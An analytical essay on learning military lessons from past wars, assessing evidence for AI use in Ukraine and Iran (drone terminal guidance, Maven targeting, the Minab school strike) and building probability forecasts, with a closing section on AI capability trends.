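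Evidence from both sides guards against boasting and against weaknesses that one side hides. In Manchuria, two British officers with the Japanese and two with the Russians independently reported that infantry was spreading out under fire, and their observation held in 1914. Yang considers it ideal to have observers with every belligerent, but found that Sterling's cases rarely did. The US Army's study of the 1973 war relied mainly on the Israelis, but its chief lesson about tanks and infantry still held, probably because the Israelis were frank about their own disasters.

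An observer who understands the mechanism behind a result can judge when to expect it again, but has to check whether the premises still hold. Calcara and colleagues used their account of hiding and finding to foresee what would happen to large drones over Ukraine, but they underrated small ones, whose loss costs little. A lesson can also hold when its explanation is poor. Observers in 1905 understood little about why armour-piercing shells failed, but the fault was still present in 1916.

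Unlike the other conditions, the fifth, an institution able to act, determines whether a true lesson does any good. The six missed lessons came true even though the forces that needed them did not act on them, as when the Red Army scattered its tanks. A capable institution can just as easily act on a false lesson, as Britain did when it built ships to ram within two years of Lissa. Still, it matters a great deal whether an institution acts on a lesson or only files a report. German airmen went home to teach after a tour in Spain, while Italy kept whole divisions there for long periods, so less of what they learned spread through the army. North Korea seems to be following the German practice. Rehman cites reports that about 3,000 of its veterans from the war against Ukraine have gone home to serve as instructors.

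Ryan cites Williamson Murray and Allan Millett's finding that between the world wars, new methods took hold where armed forces promoted and protected the officers behind them. The Soviet Union, by contrast, shot Tukhachevsky, who had developed some of its new methods.

### Does hindsight make every failure look avoidable?

Like accident investigators, people who judge old lessons by later wars have difficulty setting aside what they know about the outcome. *Falls from Height in the Construction Industry*, a review of accident research, cites the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that hindsight influences almost every accident report because investigators cannot see events as someone who did not know the outcome would have seen them.

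The objection holds for much of the record. Six of the 15 failures came mainly from later changes, such as better torpedoes and thicker armour, and closer study of the testbed war could not have prevented them. Two more came mainly from misleading evidence, and in one of these, Mahan's argument for medium guns, the problem with the evidence would have been hard for anyone to spot.

In the other seven cases, observers misread the evidence they had. That is a fair judgement because contrary evidence was available before the next war in all seven. Captains had tried and failed to ram ships in the American Civil War. German officers looked at the same defeated tanks in Spain as the British did and drew a better conclusion. Israel's campaign of June 2025 had already shown that an air force could beat modern missile defences. On Manchuria, the Modern War Institute quotes a French study which concluded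 that a front with powerful weapons and field defences was "almost impossible" to break, however brave the attackers.

Officers may have had good reason to doubt the evidence available to them. Dissenters are often wrong, as Mahan was about the big-gun ship. The armies of 1914 also knew a good deal about firepower, as HistoryNet notes. The historian Michael Howard attributed their worst losses more to inexperience and the difficulty of combining fire with movement on such a scale than to bad doctrine. But on the Somme in 1916, according to the historian Elizabeth Greenhalgh, British infantry kept to close ranks while the French beside them had adopted better tactics. Both armies faced the same problem, so its difficulty alone cannot explain the difference.

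People can use hindsight to excuse past decisions as well as to condemn them. At Le Cateau on 26 August 1914, the British artillery commander John Headlam placed his guns in the open, 50 to 200 metres from the infantry's front line. Two battery commanders judged their positions untenable and moved under cover, but Headlam ordered them back. The British lost the battle after eight hours of bombardment. Headlam later wrote, in the Royal Artillery's own history, that indirect fire had been impractical before 1914.

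### Learning from a sample of one

Organisations outside the armed forces also have to learn from very rare events. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe two ways to do this. An organisation can take in more detail about an event and interpret it in several ways, or it can simulate experience by studying events that nearly happened and working out what would have followed. They judge both strategies by reliability (roughly, whether people reach a stable and shared interpretation) and validity (whether that interpretation is correct).

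An organisation's need to agree can conflict with its need to be right, and March and colleagues ask how organisations balance the two. The French army of 1913 had agreed on the offensive and was wrong. General DePuy gave up detail for agreement when he cut the lessons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War to a short list, and this worked because most of his conclusions were sound.

Commercial aviation has adopted the first strategy. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1 rev2* (2022) observes that flying is now so safe that an industry learning only from accidents would rarely learn, and recommends treating each accident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. For wars, the value of detail depends on the level of the lesson. One war contains thousands of engagements, so Oryx could check lost tanks one by one. But a war has only one ending, no matter how much detail is recorded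 about it, which may be part of the reason lessons about weapons and methods did better than lessons about how wars go.

Simulation can estimate how some battles would have ended under different conditions, as Biddle's did for one tank battle, but the results depend on the assumptions. Outcomes that nearly happened require fewer assumptions. If Russian staffs had found the Ukrainian launchers that moved in the first days of the invasion, everyone might have concluded that missiles cannot keep an air force out. An observer who gave that possibility some weight in 2022 had good reason to doubt the lesson that missiles can keep an air force out, even before the war with Iran disproved it.

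## What is known about AI on the battlefield in Ukraine and Iran

Observers of AI in Ukraine and Iran can easily repeat most of the errors made about earlier weapons, especially trusting figures from interested parties. In these wars, AI means software that has learned from examples to recognise objects, steer a drone or summarise text. Evidence about how well it does one of these jobs does not show how well it does the others. Before trusting any number, we need to know who reported it, how many attempts it covers, what it is compared with and how heavily the enemy was jamming.

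### Recognising objects in video

A recognition program learns from labelled pictures what a tank, a truck or a person looks like. It marks anything in a video that resembles one of these and follows it from frame to frame. Ukraine's army runs such a program, Avengers, on the drone video that units share through a tool called Vezha, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Smaller programs run on cheap chips aboard the drones.

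Reports differ on how far away AI-enabled drones can recognise a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), based on Kateryna Bondar's dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, gives an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Two months later, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Both may be right, since cameras vary widely. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that most of the video Ukraine has collected comes from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on it can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

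The clearest accuracy figures come from the Pentagon. Maven, the American military's AI targeting programme, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility (Air Force Times). Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, so today's software is probably better. But Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in March 2026 that automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets because crews camouflage them. His estimate deserves some weight because he had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

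AI also processes text and speech. A Ukrainian system called Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian calls and picks out names and places. Its founder estimates that it cuts the labour by 99 per cent. The CSIS study repeats that number among its key findings without attributing it to the founder, and gives no rate of transcription errors.

### How terminal guidance works

Commentators discuss terminal guidance more than any other use of AI. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies an FPV drone towards the target area and searches for a target on a video screen. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the software flies the drone. A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs roughly $70 and uses one algorithm to follow the target and another to fly the drone.

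Vehicles and strongpoints often have portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres, which cut the pilot's link to a drone just before impact. A drone that has locked on to its target from 500 metres no longer needs the link when it comes within the jammer's range.

Lock-on does not help a drone that loses its pilot earlier. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that the Russians had placed jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, so that pilots struggled to keep contact from launch. The chance of a hit is again a product:

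P(hit) = P(drone gets close enough to lock on) × P(hit, given lock-on)

In March 2025 Euromaidan Press repeated an estimate from *Forbes* that jamming brought down at least half of all FPV drones before they reached the target. If all those losses happened before lock-on, even perfect guidance afterwards would give an overall hit rate of at most 50 per cent. An 80 per cent hit rate could therefore hold for drones that locked on but not for all drones launched. The Pentagon's 80 per cent hit rate for the F-117 in 1991 also left out earlier failures.

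### Where the 80 per cent came from

The 80 per cent hit rate cited for AI-operated drones began as a forecast. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency Brave1, said that most FPV drone units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 per cent (NDTV). That November The Christian Science Monitor still presented the figure as an official's prediction.

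In March 2025 the CSIS study reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Its basis was that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. Bondar did not count any strikes. The study's conclusion that drones become "three to four times more likely" to succeed also depends on the starting point. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is 3.5 to 4 times the 20 per cent at the top of the manual range. Highly skilled pilots, by the study's own account, reach 30 to 50 per cent, and compared with them the gain is only

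70 ÷ 50 = 1.4 to 80 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.7 times.

Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) led with another of the study's findings, that a unit needs one or two drones per target where it once needed eight or nine. This is the higher hit rate expressed as drones per hit, so it is not separate confirmation. At a 12 per cent hit rate a unit needs 1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8 drones per hit, and at 75 per cent it needs about 1.3.

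In October 2025 *War Room* presented the forecast as fact, introducing an essay by Kirichenko (2025) with the statement that AI had raised FPV accuracy from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. In 2026 The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cited the CSIS interviews as evidence that AI's impact was "already measurable".

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, claimed an improvement from 20 to 80 per cent based on preliminary results from one brigade. He sells the modules and was one of Bondar's interviewees, so his claim and the CSIS figure may share a source. The commander of a Ukrainian drone unit called Typhoon, who gave only the name Michael, disputed the 80 per cent figure. His unit had tried the technology "a couple of times" with inconclusive results, and the system locked on only when the target stood out clearly from the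 background.

### What the 2026 test can tell us

Ukraine held its first large common test of terminal guidance in 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the set-up in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven manufacturers had up to three attempts each, and six achieved the two hits needed to pass.

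The ministry did not publish the number of hits, but the rules imply a range. The six teams that passed scored two or three hits each, and the seventh scored at most one. If every team used all its attempts, between 12 and 19 of 21 drones hit, or 57 to 90 per cent. The test makes a high hit rate after lock-on plausible, but it does not establish the rate in combat, because the ministry mentioned neither jamming nor a comparison with human pilots on the same course.

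| Figure | Who reports it | Attempts | Compared with | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% | Makarchuk, Brave1, 2024 | None, a forecast | 30–50%, or 10% for new pilots | Expected loss of all links |
| 70–80% | Interviewees of CSIS, 2025 | Not counted | 10–20% | Front-line conditions, not specified |
| 80% | Azhnyuk, manufacturer | One brigade, number not given | 20% | Not specified |
| "Inconclusive" | Typhoon's commander, 2025 | "A couple" of tests | Skilled pilots | Not specified |
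| Six of seven makers passed | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026 | Up to 21 | Nothing | None mentioned |

A convincing figure would require a trial in which the same crews flew with and without the module against the same jamming and counted every launch. No such trial appears to be public.

Armies could sensibly buy terminal guidance modules even if they did not quadruple hit rates. Adding a $70 module to a $500 drone raises its price by 14 per cent, so if the drone hits once in ten attempts, the module pays for itself when the hit rate rises to 11.4 per cent. Heavy buying is therefore good evidence that the modules help, but almost no evidence of a fourfold gain.

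### How widely Ukraine uses it

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale. The automatic lock on Russia's Lancet attack drone had had problems. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies turned instead to drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which need no AI.

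Use has grown quickly since then. The defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, and that units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision. It gave no starting number, and the rise could come from more AI modules, better ones or both. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, the independent journalist Axe (2026) describes a similar trend, with AI spreading on a large scale to FPV drones in 2025 and to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. From spring 2026, the fixed-wing drones struck Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

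Terminal guidance may work better on fixed-wing drones. In May 2025 the manufacturer who called it "raw" on small quadcopters said that it normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances. A Ukrainian pilot described a 20-kilometre strike, apparently on a tank, that he said he could not have made without AI help (Reuters). This one account shows that the system can make a difference under jamming, but not how often it does.

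Ukrainian soldiers told the newspaper *Die Welt* that many HX-2 drones, made by the German AI company Helsing, were not ready to fly or crashed soon after take-off. Helsing disputed this and called its first test results encouraging (DW). Crashes soon after take-off are not evidence about the drones' guidance software.

### Navigation without satellites

Jamming cuts off satellite positioning as well as the pilot's link. A drone can still estimate its movement from how the ground passes under its camera (visual odometry), or find its position by matching the camera's view to stored satellite images. Visual odometry accumulates small errors, which a match with the satellite images can correct.

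Ukraine's long-range drones depend on automatic navigation to cross a 60-kilometre belt of Russian jamming along the border and then follow a route, often of more than 1,000 waypoints, around the air defences. One of them, the Lyutyi, reportedly made up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Its operators mostly steer the final approach by hand, so these successes are evidence for automatic navigation on the way to the target but not for automatic attack.

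Other evidence comes from demonstrations. The American company Shield AI told CSIS that in 2024 its V-BAT reconnaissance drone passed a test against seven jammers at once. It then flew 95 kilometres beyond the Ukrainian lines and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukraine hit with rockets. In a later trial in western Ukraine, a V-BAT sent pictures of a parked car to a cheap attack drone. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it found the car. None of these accounts includes the share of drones that get lost.

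Russia seems to be moving the same way. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes a step-by-step approach to autonomous decisions, especially at the front. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert reported in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in groups of two to six, that navigated by terrain and chose targets without an operator's approval. If that is accurate, these were the most autonomous weapons in the war, but the account rests on one expert's observations and includes no hit rate.

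### Gun turrets and interceptor drones

Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret, can in theory find, track and shoot down a drone by itself. Noah Sylvia, who visited Ukraine for RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, reported on 26 November 2026 that crews rarely if ever use this autonomous mode. Technicians and users described it as immature and largely ineffective because it lacked good training data. Russia keeps changing its long-range drones, so the data go out of date. Operators instead aim the turrets by remote control, which still keeps them away from the gun.

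Ukraine's interceptor drones are also less automated than their reputation suggests. Azhnyuk, who was testing one, said most Ukrainian models lacked the AI that the American Merops interceptor has. Their success against Shaheds was therefore largely due to pilots. Bondar thinks software should eventually intercept Shaheds much better than people do, because the drones now manoeuvre to escape and a pilot on a delayed video link cannot feel gusts of wind.

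### DELTA and the planning tools

DELTA is the Ukrainian forces' shared digital map. It began as a way to show where everybody was and later expanded to targeting and planning. Drones, satellites, cameras and scouts supply its information, and units open it in a web browser. Most of it runs on large commercial servers outside Ukraine, with copies of the most urgent functions close to the front. One application helps drone crews plan flights and avoid friendly fire, and another brings in the video that Avengers searches for targets.

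Most of DELTA's value does not require AI. A crew can attack a tank it sees on another unit's video. AI speeds up the search for targets, but only after somebody has connected the feeds, which is Sylvia's main argument. Ukraine's units and inventors work fairly independently of each other, which encourages new ideas but makes it hard to supply AI with steady, reliable data. Sylvia concludes that AI and automation have mattered less to Ukraine's successes than connecting its systems, and that most AI in use does narrow tasks such as tracking an object or helping a drone navigate.

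Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view in *Mapping the MilTech War*, using interviews and open sources. They call AI mainly an enabler and rank software integration and the handling of information above the performance of individual weapons. However, their chapter summary on drones calls AI "the strategic game-changer" of 2025, which is not quite consistent with that view.

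Neither study measured what DELTA adds. That would require comparing similar units with and without it, and no Ukrainian commander would take it away from a unit for an experiment.

Planning tools, which propose courses of action to a staff, are at an earlier stage, and more Ukrainian teams are trying them. Sylvia found them promising where a headquarters had enough relevant data, a capable model and officers who knew the model's limits, but such headquarters were rare. Russia may also be using AI for planning. A senior Ukrainian air-defence commander said in April 2026 that it was increasingly using AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could greatly shorten the preparation for each attack.

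### Is it a new kind of war?

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry founded in March 2026, says AI is already creating a new paradigm of warfare (Hunder 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, in which one network would recommend decisions at every level from a front-line unit to the high command. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has called the war in Ukraine one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Kasapoğlu (2026), in *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine's Drone Campaign*, argues that algorithms now dictate a battle "fought at machine speed".

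Some of these people gain if others believe them. Tsvok's job is to put AI at the centre of Ukraine's defence. Schmidt founded Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat, whose Hornet drones attack Russian vehicles. Palantir, the American data company behind much of the Pentagon's targeting software, also supplies Ukraine and can develop its products on data from the war. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI drones, since a product with AI in it "sounds really cool and sexy". These interests don't make the claims false, and Schmidt and Tsvok see more of the technology than most outsiders do.

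Curtis Buzzard, an American general with no product to sell, made more than 30 trips to Ukraine while leading military aid to it. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (2026), he stresses how fast the war is changing but describes Ukraine's AI systems as "nascent".

Sylvia and Tsvok disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tsvok was making a forecast, and in the same month Hunder noted that pilots still flew most drones. Sylvia described what units were doing in the autumn of 2026. Both think that AI needs connected data, but they differ on whether Ukraine's loosely organised forces can supply it soon. Sylvia presents evidence about the obstacles, while Tsvok presents a plan. Uses of AI described as "narrow" can still be common and important. Terminal guidance is a narrow task, and its use has probably grown more than that of any other AI function.

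### A thousand targets in a day

The best-documented use of AI in the Iran war was selecting targets. The United States used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of the Maven programme. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Computer vision marks possible targets in satellite and drone pictures. The user selects one, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. In 2024, military users in the Middle East were drawing on 179 data sources.

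*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. CSIS says the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. The number of strikes is credible, but it is much less clear how much of the increase came from software, because the first-day total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in place and how many targets staffs have listed in advance.

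A tenfold gain is nevertheless plausible, and it may owe little to AI. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software cut the collecting from 97 hours to 7, a task that took 100 hours would take 10, even if the analysis went no faster. Putting all the data on one screen could do that without any image recognition.

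The strongest comparison comes from exercises in 2023–24, in which a team of about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises have no real enemy or civilians, so they measure speed far better than they measure mistakes. The claim that language models add a further fivefold gain comes from one anonymous official.

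The role of language models in the Iran war is unclear. Anthropic's Claude was the model inside Maven, although the company had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in the war's worst known targeting error.

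### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them children, and other counts range from 150 to 175. President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school (ProPublica). The Pentagon soon opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

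The site of the Minab school had once been part of a military base. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but the targeting record was out of date. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed the changes and written a note. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the note never reached the people choosing targets because their system was not connected to the one holding the note.

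Accounts of AI's part in the mistaken strike on a school in Minab, Iran, have changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people and old data. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as causes. Many readers got this account from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose headline mentioned only AI of the four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In late October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon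 had still not published its findings by then.

These accounts can all be true. Maven may have recommended a site because its record was wrong, and a person may have approved it because there was no time or no reason to check. Semafor notes that a reviewer would have had little cause for doubt without comparing old and new pictures. The lost note also supports Sylvia's point from a different war, since better connections between databases might have saved the school when better recognition software might not have.

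Faster targeting makes such errors more frequent even if the software makes none of its own. Lawfare argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely. Suppose, for illustration, that one record in a thousand is dangerously out of date. A staff that strikes 100 targets a day would hit a wrong one about every ten days, and a staff that strikes 1,000 would hit about one a day. The real rate is unknown because the Pentagon has not published how many of its more than 13,000 strikes hit something other than the intended kind of target. CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of judgement is therefore untested. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer describes the danger as familiar in semi-autonomous warfare.

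### How strong the evidence is for each claim

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine uses terminal guidance widely, and much more than in 2024 | Well supported | The ministry, a journalist and pilots agree, though the ministry gives no totals |
| Terminal guidance helps when jamming cuts the link near the target | Well supported | The mechanism is simple, and the 2026 test fits it |
| Maven helped the United States choose and strike targets quickly in Iran | Well supported | Officials and several news organisations agree |
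| Connecting data has mattered more than AI so far | Fairly well supported | Two field studies agree, without counting results |
| Terminal guidance multiplies FPV hit rates by three or four | Weak | A forecast, interviews and a manufacturer's claim |
| Maven made targeting ten times faster | Weak | No trial separates the software from other causes |
| Autonomous drones choose their own targets in large numbers | Weak | One expert's report about Russian drones |
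| FPV hit rate per launch under jamming, with and without AI | Not measured publicly | No trial with the same crews |
| Share of all drone strikes that use AI | Not measured publicly | Ukraine publishes growth without totals |
| Rate of wrong targets with AI and without it | Not measured publicly | The Pentagon has not released its Minab findings |

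## From battlefield report to forecast

Even a well-supported claim about AI in Ukraine or Iran describes a war already under way, while a defence ministry has to buy for a war that may start years from now. To apply the claim to that later war, a forecaster can word it so that it could be proved wrong, start from a base rate, and then ask whether the effect was real, whether the next war will share the conditions that produced it, and whether the other side will find a countermeasure first.

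### A claim that can fail

"AI drones will matter in a war over Taiwan" will look true whatever happens. A usable version has a definite level, a date and a test. For terminal guidance it might read:

If China tries to land an army on Taiwan before the end of 2030, terminal guidance will at least double the hit rate of the small drones Taiwan launches at the landing force in the first month.

The claim is about one feature of one weapon. A broader claim about the whole family, such as "both sides will use some weapons that steer themselves in the final approach to the target", would almost certainly be true but of little use to a buyer. To predict the effect, such as "guided drones will defeat the landing", the forecaster would also have to be right about mines, missiles, weather and American intervention.

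No army has yet published hit rates per launch with and without the software, so a forecaster could instead name three institutes beforehand, say CSIS, RUSI and IISS, and count the claim as true if two of them conclude that it is within a year of the landing. The institutes would depend partly on what Taiwanese officers told them, but naming them in advance would stop anyone from picking the judge after seeing the result. If China never attempts a landing, the verdict is "not tested".

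### Base rates beyond the seven wars

About four in ten of the lessons that people believed after the seven testbed wars transferred. Seven wars is a small sample. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) provides a larger one, made up of forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected the forecasts from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, an army study project and a thriller by an army intelligence officer.

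They extracted 81 statements, leaving out naval, air and nuclear weapons and anything too vague to judge. They removed the authors' hedges, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020". Ten senior army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each one. A statement scored 1 if any technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76, but it varied a great deal by type of technology.

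| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at targets in sight | 0.50 |

The 38 statements about information scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 about physical effects scored 0.65. That should encourage anyone forecasting AI, which mostly processes information. The lowest score, for the nine statements about weapons fired at targets in sight, is less informative than it looks because four of the nine form two contradictory pairs. One author expected airborne lasers and electromagnetic guns, while another expected neither, so about half of those four statements had to be wrong whatever engineers achieved.

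The average score of 0.76 is nearly twice the four in ten from the testbed wars because the scientists judged whether a technology existed, while a lesson from a war is about what it does to an enemy. By their standard, an 1866 prediction that navies would soon build ships to ram would have earned full marks. The scientists also did not count important weapons that the forecasters failed to mention, though Kott and Perconti call such omissions just as serious an error. The score also depends heavily on what counts as success. In an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, forecasts had to name a year and come close to it, and only 14 per cent of those looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded.

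Terminal guidance already exists, so the 0.76 score does not apply to it. Such scores are useful for forecasting technology that does not yet work, such as the network that Ukraine's AI chief expects to recommend decisions at every level of command. That network has to work first, and then it has to matter in war. Multiplying the 0.87 score for information technologies by the 0.4 rate for lessons gives a probability of about 0.35 for both to happen. This is only a rough guide, since the study covered horizons of twenty years or more.

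### Terminal guidance over Taiwan

The three questions combine into a product:

P(effect) = P(real) × P(conditions match, given real) × P(not countered, given both)

The inputs below are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that terminal guidance really doubles hit rates per launch. The mechanism is simple, and Ukraine's 2026 test fits it. The gain over skilled pilots may be less than double, but Taiwan would probably rely on many new pilots, who benefit more from the guidance.

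I estimate a 0.6 chance that conditions in a Chinese landing on Taiwan would match those in Ukraine. A landing would put vehicles and boats within a few miles of the defenders, under heavy jamming, much as at the Ukrainian front. But the software would have to recognise landing craft at sea, often in rain, and there is no combat video of a Chinese landing to train it on. Taiwan's crews and stocks would also have to survive the first missile strikes.

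Give 0.5 to the chance that China has no adequate countermeasure. Smoke, decoys, guns and interceptor drones all work against a drone that no longer needs its radio link. China has the world's largest drone industry and has had years to watch the war. The result is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24.

That estimate is well below the four in ten for lessons in general. If all three factors were equal, each would have to be about 0.74 to give 0.4. The forecaster is therefore assuming that terminal guidance is slightly better evidenced than the usual lesson, less likely to meet the same conditions and much more likely to meet a countermeasure. A forecaster who can't defend those comparisons should move the estimate back towards 0.4.

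Changing one factor at a time shows which of them deserves more research.

| Factor | Low value and result | Middle | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.5 gives 15% | 0.8 gives 24% | 0.95 gives 29% |
| Conditions match | 0.3 gives 12% | 0.6 gives 24% | 0.9 gives 36% |
| Not countered | 0.2 gives 10% | 0.5 gives 24% | 0.8 gives 38% |

Commentators argue most about the hit rate, but settling it would raise the forecast only from 24 to 30 per cent. Certainty that China had no countermeasure would double the forecast. An analyst with a month to spare should therefore study Chinese exercises and purchases of defences against drones. The forecast is 3 per cent with every factor at its low value and 68 per cent with every factor at its high value. Most of that range comes from assuming that the forecaster is wrong in the same direction three times.

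### What multiplying leaves out

A ministry usually cares about a broader outcome than the one in the forecast. It wants to know whether small drones will do heavy damage to a landing force, and they could do that without AI, for example by trailing fibre-optic cables. If the chance of heavy damage by some other route is 30 per cent when terminal guidance disappoints, the total is

0.24 + 0.76 × 0.3 ≈ 0.47.

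Someone who stopped at 24 per cent would have been too pessimistic about small drones, as Calcara and colleagues were in 2022.

Weapons also improve, as the Patriot did after 1991. There is a 0.2 chance that the doubling is not real in 2026, but better software might still make it real by 2030. If the odds of that are even, it adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03 to the forecast.

Forecasters can easily forget the words "given real" and "given both" in the formula. An army works harder to counter a weapon that hurts it, so the better terminal guidance is, the more likely the enemy is to counter it. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a countermeasure without assuming that the weapon works will underestimate it and get too high a product.

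Long chains of conditions also push estimates down. Six steps at 0.8 each give 26 per cent, and a forecaster can nearly always think of a sixth step. Three questions are enough for most purposes, and the base rate can be used to check them. Finally, the formula treats each answer as yes or no, although ten of the 47 tested lessons from the seven wars transferred only in part. A countermeasure might cut the module's gain from 100 to 50 per cent, and the claim would then fail although the module was still worth buying.

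### How soon a limit of 2026 will expire

Reports from Ukraine contain many statements about what AI cannot yet do. Some of these statements will go out of date faster than any from the earlier wars.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Two more years at that pace would mean 24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, or about a hundredfold increase. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier figures to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed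 by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way.

People who follow AI progress professionally still misjudge it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best AI time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model scored about 12 hours. By March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

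Progress is slower on work that a computer can't mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research institute Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the time horizons implied by benchmark scores, at an 80 per cent success rate, were 33 times longer than the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the figure from Google's.

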